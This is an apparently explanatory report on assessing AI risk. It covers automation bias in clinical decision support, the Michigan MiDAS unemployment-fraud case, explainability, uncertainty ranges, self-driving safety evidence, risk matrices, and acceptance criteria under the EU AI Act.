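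A wrong output can also distort the evidence people would use to notice the error. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians gave more doses of a drug to simulated patients whom an AI system had wrongly labelled as highly sensitive to it, and then judged the drug more effective in those patients. The physicians' attitudes to AI made no detectable difference.

Asking staff whether they trust a system may not reveal how much they rely on it. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when correcting them took extra work. Correcting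 mistakes also takes extra work for a nurse who is covering two wards at night.

Some studies find no automation bias. The same pilot study contrasts its result with a 2025 experiment in which 223 dermatologists relied mainly on their own judgement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks suited to their work, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result.

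Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases and the product didn't exist, so these figures are weak evidence of the size of the effect in a real clinic, which a hospital would have to measure for itself.

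### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

The person affected by a decision can be a safeguard too, because she often knows facts that the system lacks. She can use them only if she knows about the decision and the reasons for it.

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud by people who had claimed benefits. MiDAS used logic trees, which are fixed chains of if-then rules, rather than a trained model. When it flagged a claim, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. According to *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, certain answers or a failure to reply led to a finding of fraud.

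The questionnaire told claimants that "a question of eligibility and/or qualification has been raised on this claim", but not what the question was. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (2021), the judge in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote that this "woefully falls short" of proper notice. After a finding of fraud, MiDAS sent more notices. One explained why the agency thought it had overpaid, for example because the claimant had quit a named job on a given date. The notice about fraud said only that the claimant's actions "indicate you intentionally misled and/or concealed information". A claimant could use a payslip to dispute the date, but would find it very hard to disprove the alleged intent because the notice gave no details of it.

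The state later reviewed 22,427 of the cases and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). That figure covers only cases that the computer decided alone, though people sometimes apply it to everyone MiDAS flagged. Staff had some involvement in roughly 28,000 other cases, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that a state court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024.

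The federal case ended less clearly for the claimants. In 2023, the appeals court granted two agency supervisors immunity without deciding whether the forms were unconstitutional. Only four claimants remained in that part of the case, and the state had not cut off ongoing benefits for any of them. Each had 30 days to protest and several levels of appeal before the state took any money.

Those rights were of little use to people who didn't know about them. In the Sixth Circuit case *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the claimants alleged that MiDAS sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer used, and that most learned of the fraud finding only after the deadline to appeal had passed.

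### Separating the rules from the secrecy

Opacity was only part of what went wrong in Michigan.

| Feature of MiDAS | Type of problem | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply counted as fraud | Rule | A finding of fraud without evidence | Require evidence of intent |
| Reporting no income for some weeks of a quarter counted as fraud if the person had earned anything in that quarter (as alleged) | Rule | Truthful reports looked false | Match wages to particular weeks |
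| The questionnaire gave no grounds for suspicion | Opacity | Honest people couldn't answer the real question | State the grounds |
| Questionnaires went to unused online accounts (as alleged) | Delivery | Some people never had a chance to reply | Send letters as well |

The agency's rules produced the false accusations, and opacity removed a chance to correct them. If the agency had kept its rules but written clear forms, claimants who read the forms could have sent in payslips, but those who never saw them would still have received a finding of fraud. If it had improved the rules but kept the vague forms, far fewer people would have needed to defend themselves. The rules probably caused more of the harm, although no official review has measured how much each contributed.

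Even in a single case, it is hard to tell whether the claimant read the questionnaire. Someone opened one claimant's online account 22 times between the first questionnaire and the fraud finding, but she couldn't say whether she had read the questionnaire.

The logic trees were easy to interpret, so MiDAS is evidence about bad rules and withheld reasons, and offers little evidence about neural networks. An agency lawyer, Stephen Geskey, testified that he had recommended against using the logic trees to find fraud. The judge noted that adding a basic reason to the questionnaire would have cost the state little. *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) describes a 2017 agreement in which the agency committed to clearer forms, fraud decisions sent by post as well as email, and wage records that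 it could match to individual weeks.

### When investigators can't find the cause

For years, the state didn't explain whether MiDAS had malfunctioned or had worked as designed with the wrong settings, according to the Michigan news service Gongwer. The lawsuits later made its logic trees public. A court can order an agency to disclose rules like these, but disclosure wouldn't make a neural network readable.

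However, investigators may not need to understand how the network works internally. After the fatal crash in Tempe, the NTSB used the car's recorded data to trace its errors, without an explanation of why the software had classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle.

The hospital could store the inputs, score, model version and delivery time for every patient the example alert assesses. If a patient died after staff received no warning, the hospital could then check whether a lactate result was missing, the score had fallen just below the cut-off, or the pager had lost the message. Without the record, it could not tell these causes apart.

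Opacity makes it harder to settle who was responsible for an error. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) points out that the AI Act requires traceability but doesn't resolve how to divide responsibility when a person and an AI system reach a decision together. For example, a nurse could take the blame for trusting an alert she had no way to check.

### Whether explanations reduce risk

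Some experiments have had better results than the one with the biased model. Hatherley and colleagues describe a study in which radiologists' accuracy in identifying lung lesions was 4.7 percentage points higher when the AI system came with heatmaps. The radiologists were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. But *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises a 2021 experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept advice whether or not it was correct. Accuracy was no better than when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

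These results may be compatible if an explanation's usefulness depends on whether it gives the user something to check. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. A heatmap that marks a possible lesion shows a radiologist where to look, and she can then see whether a lesion is there. A heatmap for pneumonia also shows the area the model relied on, but a cloudy patch there could be heart failure instead, so looking at it may not settle the diagnosis.

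As with the power grid dashboard, a screen that explains each alert would not help the 200 patients the example alert misses. To help them, the hospital would have to display scores and missing inputs for every patient, flagged or not.

Another option is to have nurses record their own judgement before seeing whether the alert has gone off. Both Hatherley et al. and *Trusting the Tool* describe this kind of step, known as cognitive forcing, as a way to reduce over-reliance. It takes more of the nurses' time, but it also covers patients the alert misses.

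### Interpretable models or more testing

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Hatherley and colleagues quote, argues that any explanation added to an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary. Her argument is a reason to use models that people can understand from the start.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that doctors' explanations often don't describe how they reached a judgement, and that people rely on those explanations anyway. A rough explanation can also help users predict what a model will do. This is a reasonable answer for a doctor deciding how much weight to give an output, but it is less convincing for a developer looking for a fault, because the fault may lie where the explanation and the model differ.

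*Sources of Risk of AI Systems* acknowledges the usual objection to interpretable models, that their simplicity can make them less accurate. Suppose an interpretable version of the example alert detects 76% of sepsis cases instead of 80%.

| Version | Missed by the alert | Caught by staff | Serious harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable, staff stay watchful | 240 | 70% | 7.2 |
| Opaque, staff trust its silence | 200 | 50% | 10 |
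| Opaque, staff stay watchful | 200 | 70% | 6 |

The interpretable version is safer only if being able to read the model keeps staff watchful, which it may not do. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* reports that people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of using it.

Testing lets a hospital measure how often the alert misses older patients without knowing why. The hospital can then tell the nurses, who arguably need that information more than an account of the model's weights. But a test covers only the conditions in the test data. A clinician who can read the model might notice its dependence on lactate orders while every test still looks fine, before the hospital changes its ordering policy.

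The hospital should also test the staff and the alert together, as the article's title suggests. It could give nurses simulated patients with sepsis, half with no alert system and half with a system that stays silent. With about 90 cases in each half, the hospital would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 50% in the share of cases nurses catch. It would need more cases if each nurse handled several, because the same nurse's answers tend to be similar.

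For the example alert, these tests should probably decide which model to use, with the interpretable version preferred if the results are close. Decisions about benefits or jobs are different because people need reasons to contest them. If a claimant is accused of fraud, knowing that the system is 95% accurate doesn't help her identify which fact about her case to dispute.

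## Estimating probability and severity under uncertainty

The estimate of six serious harms a year for the example alert depends on how many patients the model misses, how many of those the staff catch, and how often late treatment causes serious harm. A real hospital wouldn't know any of these numbers exactly, so its assessor can work with ranges. But the assessor first needs to know why each number is uncertain, because evidence that reduces one kind of uncertainty may not reduce another.

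### Chance, missing knowledge and harms nobody has thought of

Even if the long-run average were exactly six, chance variation would change the count from year to year. The count would fall between 2 and 11 in about 19 years out of 20, so a hospital with four serious harms one year and nine the next may not have become more dangerous. No amount of research can make next year's count predictable, but chance variation averages out over a long record. Over ten years, the yearly average would usually be between 4.5 and 7.5.

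Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. The alert's true sensitivity might be 74% or 85%, and the hospital can learn more by testing the alert on more patients.

These two are easy to confuse in a trained model. A model with fixed weights normally gives the same record the same score, so chance mainly affects which patients arrive. Since a model's faults are mostly systematic, Khlaaf argues that hardware-style failure rates don't suit it. A miss rate still makes sense for the example alert, but it depends on the mix of patients as well as the model, so it can change when the mix does.

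The model's confidence score is a poor measure of the uncertainty that comes from limited training data. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* explains that predictions are usually more reliable for cases far from the model's decision boundary (the line between "alert" and "no alert"), but only where there was plenty of training data. Where there was little, the position of the boundary is itself uncertain. A high confidence score for a rare type of patient may therefore be weak evidence that the prediction is correct.

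Finally, the estimate leaves out harms that nobody has thought of. If a ward manager unexpectedly starts sending home the patients with the lowest scores, the calculation won't include the resulting injuries, and testing the model on another thousand records wouldn't reveal them. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) separates risks that nobody understands or expects from those that are understood in principle but that the assessment has overlooked. For example, a night nurse may know that pagers don't work in the basement, and assessors could learn this by asking her.

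| Type of uncertainty | In the example alert | What reduces it | Does a 95% interval for sensitivity include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance variation | Four harms one year, nine the next | A longer record, for averages only | Only the luck in which patients were tested |
| Epistemic uncertainty | True sensitivity unknown | More and better test cases | Partly |
| Harms nobody has thought of | Low scores used to discharge patients | Incident reports, trials, staff from outside the project | No |

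### The example alert as a range

Suppose the provider tested the alert on 100 patients with sepsis and it detected 80. The 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 71% to 87%. If many hospitals ran the same test and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would include the true value. The interval accounts for chance in which 100 patients were tested, but not for any difference between those patients and the ones on the ward.

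Nurses and managers think staff catch between 50% and 80% of the patients the alert misses. The hospital also reviewed 60 patients who were treated late and found that six had suffered serious harm, which gives an interval of about 5% to 20% for the probability of serious harm after late treatment.

| | Every value favourable | Point estimate | Every value unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87% | 80% | 71% |
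| Patients missed by the alert | 130 | 200 | 290 |
| Share caught by staff | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| Treatment starts late | 26 | 60 | 145 |
| Share seriously harmed | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Serious harms a year | 1.3 | 6 | 29 |

The result is between 1.3 and 29, a range wide enough to justify almost any decision. This range also overstates the likely spread, because its ends assume that all three values are favourable or all three are unfavourable. If each unfavourable value had a 2.5% chance of being reached or exceeded, and the three were independent, the chance of reaching or exceeding all three would be 0.025³, or about one in 64,000.

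Simulation gives a more realistic range. A computer picks a value for each of the three inputs, with values near the point estimate more likely than those at the ends, multiplies them through and records the number of harms. It then repeats this many thousands of times. For the example alert, the middle 95% of results run from about 3.4 to 15 harms a year. (The calculation uses the spread implied by the 100 test cases for sensitivity, and triangular distributions that peak at 70% and 10% for the other two.)

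About 70% of the results are above six, and the average is eight. The point estimate was somewhat optimistic because staff performance and the harm rate both have more room to be worse than expected than to be better.

The simulation also shows that the hospital would learn more by reviewing the records of patients treated late than by testing the model further. Testing the model on 1,000 patients instead of 100 would narrow the range only slightly, to between 3.7 and 14. If the hospital could establish from the records that late treatment seriously harms exactly 10% of patients, the range would shrink to between 3.8 and 11.

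A simulation can still understate the risk if it treats related inputs as unrelated. An understaffed hospital may catch fewer of the missed patients and take longer to treat them. If those two problems always worsened together, the upper end of the range would rise from 15 to about 19.

Estimating severity requires the same care, because late treatment can lead to several outcomes. Suppose that, on average, one of the six seriously harmed patients dies each year. By chance, 37% of years would still have no deaths, so a year without one is weak evidence that the alert is safe.

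### The rule of three

There is a simple way to work out how little such a year proves. If an event has probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* that would make a clean record this lucky only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If none of 60 patients treated late died, the death rate could still be as high as 3/60, or 5%, which would mean three deaths a year. If all 300 test messages sent to the hospital's pagers arrived, the pagers might still lose up to 1% of messages, or eight of the 800 correct warnings each year.

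The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that the probability of the event stays the same, that the trials resemble future use, and that somebody would notice the event if it happened. Pager tests on a quiet Tuesday morning may not resemble future use. The rule also applies only if the event has never occurred in the trials. After one event in *n* trials, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/*n*.

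### How many miles would prove a car safe?

The best-known use of this reasoning is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND on how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The American death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

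That is the easiest version of the test, since it assumes perfect driving and shows only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. The table gives the distances needed for more demanding goals, all with 95% confidence.

| Goal | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
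| Estimate the rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Have an 80% chance of showing that cars are better than people, if they are 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

If self-driving cars had a death rate only 5% lower than human drivers, it would take 215 billion miles of driving to show the difference. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't "drive their way to safety" before release and need other evidence, such as simulations and tests of particular scenarios.

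*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that calculations like these rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection is fair for small counts but makes little difference to the figures above. The 275-million-mile figure comes from an exact formula, and 8.8 billion miles would involve about 96 deaths, enough for the bell curve to work reasonably well.

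In a 2025 discussion on a safety engineering mailing list, Derek Jones asked why anyone would assume a fleet of only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer could prove before putting a large fleet on the road. Jones's fleet would expose the public to the cars before it produced that evidence.

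### The evidence by 2026

Waymo has since come close to the smallest of these distances. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over that distance. A record of no deaths would therefore only just support the claim that the cars are no deadlier than people, and a single death would undermine it, even if the cars really were safer.

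Less severe crashes provide much stronger evidence. Waymo reports 95% (55) fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than its benchmark for human drivers in the same cities. That implies about three such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. Even allowing for chance in so small a count, the reduction would be at least 85% if the benchmark is right.

The benchmark is harder to get right. Waymo adjusts it for the areas where its cars drive most and leaves out motorways. When comparing injuries of any severity, Waymo also corrects for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that are not reported to the police, a national figure that may not hold in each city. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, so their record is little evidence of how safely they would drive on a country lane in snow.

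An independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), points in the same direction. It compared federal reports of crashes involving automated vehicles with police records of human crashes. The researchers first narrowed 736 crashes to the 22% that they judged a person would normally have reported. According to Carrier Management (2026), 64 of these involved Waymo cars without a driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate. Chance could put the rate anywhere between about 1.0 and 1.6, still far below the human rate, but a different judgment of which crashes are reportable could shift it further. The president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, where the researchers work, calls the cars safer "on a limited scale" in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026).

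There is now strong evidence that these cars injure fewer people on the streets where they operate, but the evidence on deaths is still thin. None of this evidence transfers automatically to another company's cars. It may not even transfer to the next version of the same software, because the mileage argument assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Strigini accepts that this assumption is normally wrong, but finds the calculation useful because a claim that fails under ideal conditions will also fail under real ones.

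He also argues that evidence from miles driven should add to what engineers already know instead of replacing it. Suppose a car is either good, with 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, or bad, with 5. The good car is about 9.5 times as likely as the bad one to drive 50 million miles without a death.

| Confidence that the car is good, before driving | After 50 million miles without a death |
|---|---|
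| 10% | 51% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 90% | 99% |

The same clean record can leave one assessor nearly certain that a system is safe and another only about 50% confident, depending on how confident each was at the start. Careful design and testing beforehand therefore matter a lot, because they can justify higher initial confidence, but a developer can also reach a high estimate of safety simply by starting out overconfident.

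### Safeguards that fail together

Hospitals and carmakers often rely on several safeguards in a row, and multiplying their failure rates can make the combination look extremely safe. Each rate must apply to the cases that the earlier safeguards let through, as the staff's 30% does in the example alert.

Suppose the hospital finds that staff overlook sepsis in 30% of *all* 1,000 patients who have it. The alert misses 20%, so if the misses were independent, staff and the alert would both miss 6%, or 60 patients. But both depend on vital signs, and the recorded vital signs are out of date for 200 of these patients.

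| | Vital signs up to date | Out of date | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Alert misses | 10% (80) | 60% (120) | 20% (200) |
| Staff miss | 20% (160) | 70% (140) | 30% (300) |
| Both miss | 2% (16) | 42% (84) | 10% (100) |

The true number of late treatments is 100, not 60, and the expected number of serious harms is 10, not 6. Each safeguard performs as measured, so checking them separately wouldn't reveal the problem. Keeping every patient's vital signs up to date could reduce late treatments without any change to the model. If the rates in the first column of the table then applied to everyone, only 20 patients would get treatment late.

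The error can be much larger for safeguards that rarely fail. Suppose the hospital sends each warning by two routes, a pager and a phone, and each fails 1% of the time. If the failures were unrelated, both would fail for one warning in 10,000. But if a tenth of each route's failures come from the same network outage, both fail for about 11 in 10,000. A third such route on the same network would appear to cut the risk to one in a million, but the outage would still stop at least one warning in 1,000.

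The hospital should therefore measure the combined failure directly where it can, by counting the patients that both the alert and the staff missed. If such cases are too rare to count, an assessor can at least list what the safeguards share, such as a network, a data feed, a supplier or a tired nurse.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations skip this arithmetic and use a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. The assessor finds the cell for each risk and reads off a rating, often a colour.

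Suppose that in the hospital's matrix, a yearly probability of 1% to 10% is medium and anything above 10% is high. Severity is medium if one to nine patients are seriously harmed. The overall risk is medium if probability and severity are both medium, and high if one is high and the other is medium.

| | Unnoticed laboratory data fault | Pager failure on one ward |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in a year | 9% | 11% |
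| Patients seriously harmed if it happens | 9 | 1 |
| Expected serious harms a year | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Rating | Medium | High |

A hospital that followed the ratings would fix the pagers first, although the expected harm from the laboratory fault is about seven times as large. Two risks in the same cell can differ even more, since expected harm within the medium-medium cell can range from 0.01 to 0.9 a year.

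In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps fewer than one in ten. When severe events are rarer than mild ones, as they usually are in safety work, the ratings can be worse than random guesses. He also objected that the ratings depend on subjective judgements, especially about severity, and don't determine how an organisation should divide its budget.

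An assessor can also change a rating without changing the risk. A failure with a 12% yearly probability is rated high on this matrix. If the assessor enters it as two failures, one for the day shift and one for the night shift, each has a probability of about 6% and is rated medium.

People who use matrices reply that the method is quick and that filling in a matrix gets people talking. If a nurse and an engineer put the same failure in different cells, they learn that they disagree and may find out why within a few minutes. A more elaborate method can also make probabilities that are mostly guesses look more precise than they are.

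This argument is a reasonable case for holding the meeting, but not for relying on the ranking it produces. A matrix can separate trivial risks from ones that need work. For risks near a boundary, or decisions that involve serious money, the assessor should write down the estimated numbers and compare those. The matrix's probability bands also need numerical limits, though two risks in the same band can still differ a hundredfold. In Khlaaf's framework, for example, one sample hazard is rated "occasional", which covers probabilities from one in 1,000 to one in ten.

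### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace use probabilistic risk assessment, which traces the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimates the probability of each step. Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted it for general-purpose AI, where failure rates are unavailable and the worst outcomes may have no precedent.

An assessor first lists the system's features, including its capabilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect. For each feature, the assessor asks what harm would become possible if that feature were as strong as it plausibly could be and the others stayed the same. The framework covers harm from competence as well as from failure. For example, a model can be dangerous because it is very good at finding software vulnerabilities.

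The assessor then turns each threat into a chain of steps. A simple chain for misuse would be

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, given that it exists) × P(harm, given misuse)

Each factor is conditional on the one before, so the steps needn't be independent. The numbers are hard to find. For example, a test in which testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts would be evidence about one step, but real attackers may be more skilled, persistent or numerous than the testers. For threats that share causes, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest Bayesian networks, diagrams that show how the probability of each event depends on others.

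The assessor picks one of nine likelihood levels instead of estimating an exact probability. The highest level covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest covers anything rarer than one in a trillion. Severity has six levels, up to global catastrophe. One scenario can have several pairs of likelihood and severity levels, for example a fairly likely minor outcome and an unlikely disastrous one. A table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9, and the assessor records the evidence and assumptions behind it.

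Broad probability bands suit evidence this imprecise. The simulated range for the example alert, 3.4 to 15 harms in 20,000 admissions, fits inside a single band from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. But an alert that leads to six serious harms a year would fall in the same band as one that leads to ten, which wouldn't help a hospital choose between them. The method is therefore better for deciding which dangers deserve attention than for comparing similar products.

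The final table is also a risk matrix, so it can misrank risks in some of the ways Cox described. The headline figure for each group of features is the highest risk level among its scenarios. This prevents a serious risk from being hidden by an average, but it ignores how many other scenarios there are. If each band covers a tenfold range of risk, ten scenarios in one band can add up to as much risk as one in the band above. Readers can see this only by checking the accompanying count of scenarios.

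Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their method. People find it hard to tell one very small probability from another, and the examples in the tool may steer assessors towards familiar threats. Estimates for events that have never happened are hard to validate and may not be perfectly reproducible, and the method can't fully account for harms nobody has imagined. It also takes considerable expertise and time. They defend it as "a mediocre answer to the right question", which seems reasonable if the alternative is no estimate at all, provided that nobody later cites the estimate as a measurement.

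### Asking experts

Where data is missing, most of these numbers come from people's judgment. Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting it. Wisakanto and colleagues use a version of the Delphi technique, in which assessors make their estimates separately, compare the reasons for any large differences and then revise. They start separately because people in a meeting tend to shift their estimates towards the first number they hear.

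Suppose three clinicians estimate the share of sepsis cases missed by an AI system that staff catch, and answer 80%, 70% and 50%. These estimates imply four, six and ten serious harms a year. The average, 67%, implies about 6.7, but assessors should also find out why the estimates differ. The first clinician may work days and the third nights, and both may be right about their own shift. If so, and 40% of the missed cases occur at night, staff catch 68% overall, and the hospital needs another night nurse more than another estimate.

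When assessors still disagree after the discussion, Wisakanto and colleagues keep the highest reasonable estimate, which would be ten in this example, to avoid understating the risk. However, a larger team will tend to report a higher risk for the same system under this rule. An organisation that uses it to compare two systems should use teams of the same size and also report the middle estimate.

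Little evidence exists on how closely AI risk assessors agree with each other. Wisakanto and colleagues leave that question to future studies, and their tool was still in early user testing when they described it. The four raters who sorted the AI Act's requirements agreed fairly well, but they were classifying sentences, which is easier than estimating the probability of something that has never happened.

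Experts who have read the same three papers may agree closely and all be wrong. A better check of accuracy than agreement is to ask each expert for 90% ranges on 20 quantities that somebody can look up, such as last year's sepsis admissions. About 18 of the ranges should contain the true value. If only 12 do, the expert's ranges for unknown quantities are probably too narrow as well. Experts who reviewed the framework recommended adding some kind of calibration exercise before assessments begin.

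### When nobody can give a probability

Sometimes there is too little evidence to estimate even a broad range. For example, a hospital about to install a new type of model, with no test results for its own patients, has no sound basis for choosing between a 5% and a 50% miss rate.

One option is to rank risks by severity alone. Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer that can't estimate the probability of harm lists the possible consequences and uses those to evaluate and control the risk. Assessors then still consider a potentially fatal failure when nobody can say how likely it is. But this method also ranks a one-in-a-billion chance of death above a broken wrist that happens every week, so assessors should go back to using probabilities as soon as they are available.

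Another option is to assume that the failure happens. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, has treated the probability of a software failure as 100% when classifying software by how much harm it could do. Safeguards outside the software may still prevent harm, so assuming a failure does not mean assuming harm.

If the example alert missed every sepsis case, there would be as many serious harms as with the alert switched off, which is 30 a year if staff catch 70% of cases and 50 if they catch only half. These figures show how much the hospital would be relying on the model, and how much its other safeguards would have to do if the model failed completely. They are not forecasts, because any alert a hospital would buy catches some cases.

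However, this assumption makes good and bad models look identical, so it can't help the hospital choose between them or show whether an update improved one. It works best as a starting point. If the hospital first runs the new model for three months without showing its alerts to staff, it will see about 250 patients with sepsis in that time and can replace the assumed 100% miss rate with a measured one before any nurse depends on the alerts.

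## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

To decide whether to use the example alert, a hospital has to compare the estimate of 3.4 to 15 serious harms a year with an acceptance criterion. This is a limit on residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards and other controls are in place. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the hospital has to reduce the risk further, find a good reason to tolerate it, or do without the alert.

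### Setting the limit before the results

The hospital should write the criterion down before anyone sees the estimate. By the time the results arrive, the hospital may have paid for the software and trained its staff, and a manager who wants to go ahead could find reasons to accept almost any figure. Article 9 of the AI Act similarly requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and probability thresholds defined in advance.

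Suppose the hospital's records show that, before it introduced the alert, late sepsis treatment seriously harmed about 20 patients a year. The alert is supposed to make care safer, so requiring only that this number not rise would be a weak criterion. The hospital decides that the alert must at least halve it, to 10 or fewer.

The criterion also has to specify which part of the estimate counts. The simulation's results would pass if judged by their average, which was eight, but fail if judged by the upper end of their range, which was 15. About one result in five was above the limit of 10.

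Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) write in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that a cautious assessor can use the upper end of a range, while one who mainly wants to avoid needless regulation can use the lower end. They warn of "risk hacking", in which a provider picks whichever interpretation suits it. For example, a provider that counts only observed harms has a reason to collect little data, because unobserved harms get a probability of zero.

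Using the upper end reverses that incentive, because weaker evidence then leads to a higher reported risk. With no deaths among 60 patients treated late, the upper limit for the death rate was 5%. With no deaths among only ten patients, it would have been about 26%.

If the average of eight is right, rejecting the alert out of caution would lead to about 12 more serious harms every year. So if an estimate fails the criterion, the hospital should look for better controls before giving up on the alert.

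The limit of 10 is a value judgement, and the people who set such limits are rarely the people at risk. The draft European standard prEN 18228 defines acceptable risk in terms of "the current values of society", and describes consultation as useful when a provider sets its criteria. CEN-CENELEC also allow proxies, such as patient groups or independent experts, to speak for those affected. For the example alert, the hospital could ask former sepsis patients and night nurses whether 10 seems right.

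### Safer design, then protection, then information

ISO 14971 and Article 9 both put controls in an order of preference. The provider first makes the design safer, then adds protective measures against the danger that remains, and relies on information and training for users last. These are possible controls for two faults in the example alert:

| Type of control | A lactate result is missing | The pager software loses a warning |
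|---|---|---|
| Safer design | The alert shows "no score" instead of treating the result as normal | The software resends the warning until someone acknowledges it |
| Protective measure | A monitor notifies technicians when results stop arriving | A second message goes out over a different network |
| Information | The manual tells nurses to check for missing results | The manual tells nurses not to rely on the pager |

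Information comes last because it works only if people read it, remember it and have time to act on it. In the prescribing experiment described earlier, students who had been warned that the alerts were occasionally wrong still missed most of the unsafe medicines that the system failed to flag.

The same control can also count as one level for the provider and another for the hospital. If a hospital schedules nurses to check every patient every four hours, it has added a protective measure. But a provider that recommends these checks in its manual has only supplied information, and shouldn't claim their full benefit unless the hospital commits to doing them.

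A design change can create new risks, so the assessor has to check for them. Suppose the provider lowers the alert's threshold, which raises sensitivity from 80% to 85% but also raises the false-alarm rate from 10% to 15%. If staff catch 70% of the patients the alert misses, the 50 extra detections prevent about 1.5 serious harms a year. But the change also adds 950 false alarms, which cause about one serious harm if one in 1,000 leads to a serious drug reaction. The extra alarms may also tire the nurses. If they then catch only 65% of the patients the alert still misses, late treatment causes another 0.75 serious harms, and the change does slightly more harm than good.

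Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", so a provider can't ignore a feasible improvement just because the estimated risk is already below the acceptable limit. If a risk is still above the limit and further control isn't practicable, ISO 14971 allows the manufacturer to weigh the medical benefits against that risk.

### Adding up what remains

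Each risk can pass its own test while the total is too high. Suppose the hospital introduces the four-hourly checks, and staff then catch 80% of the patients the alert misses. The remaining risks might look like this:

| Cause | Calculation | Expected serious harms a year |
|---|---|---|
| The alert and staff both miss a patient | 200 × 0.20 × 0.10 | 4.0 |
| A false alarm leads to unneeded drugs | 1,900 × 0.001 | 1.9 |
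| A laboratory data fault goes unnoticed | 0.09 × 9 | 0.8 |
| The pagers lose 1% of correct warnings | 8 × 0.20 × 0.10 | 0.2 |
| Total | | 6.9 |

The total is over 70% higher than the largest entry. ISO 14971 and Article 9 both require a judgement on overall residual risk as well as on each risk.

Adding up the remaining risks is only part of deciding whether they are acceptable. Their causes may not be independent, since one network outage could stop both the laboratory results and the pagers. Separate controls can also depend on the same nurse, who can't check four different screens every hour. The total leaves out unequal treatment, which the hospital has to judge separately.

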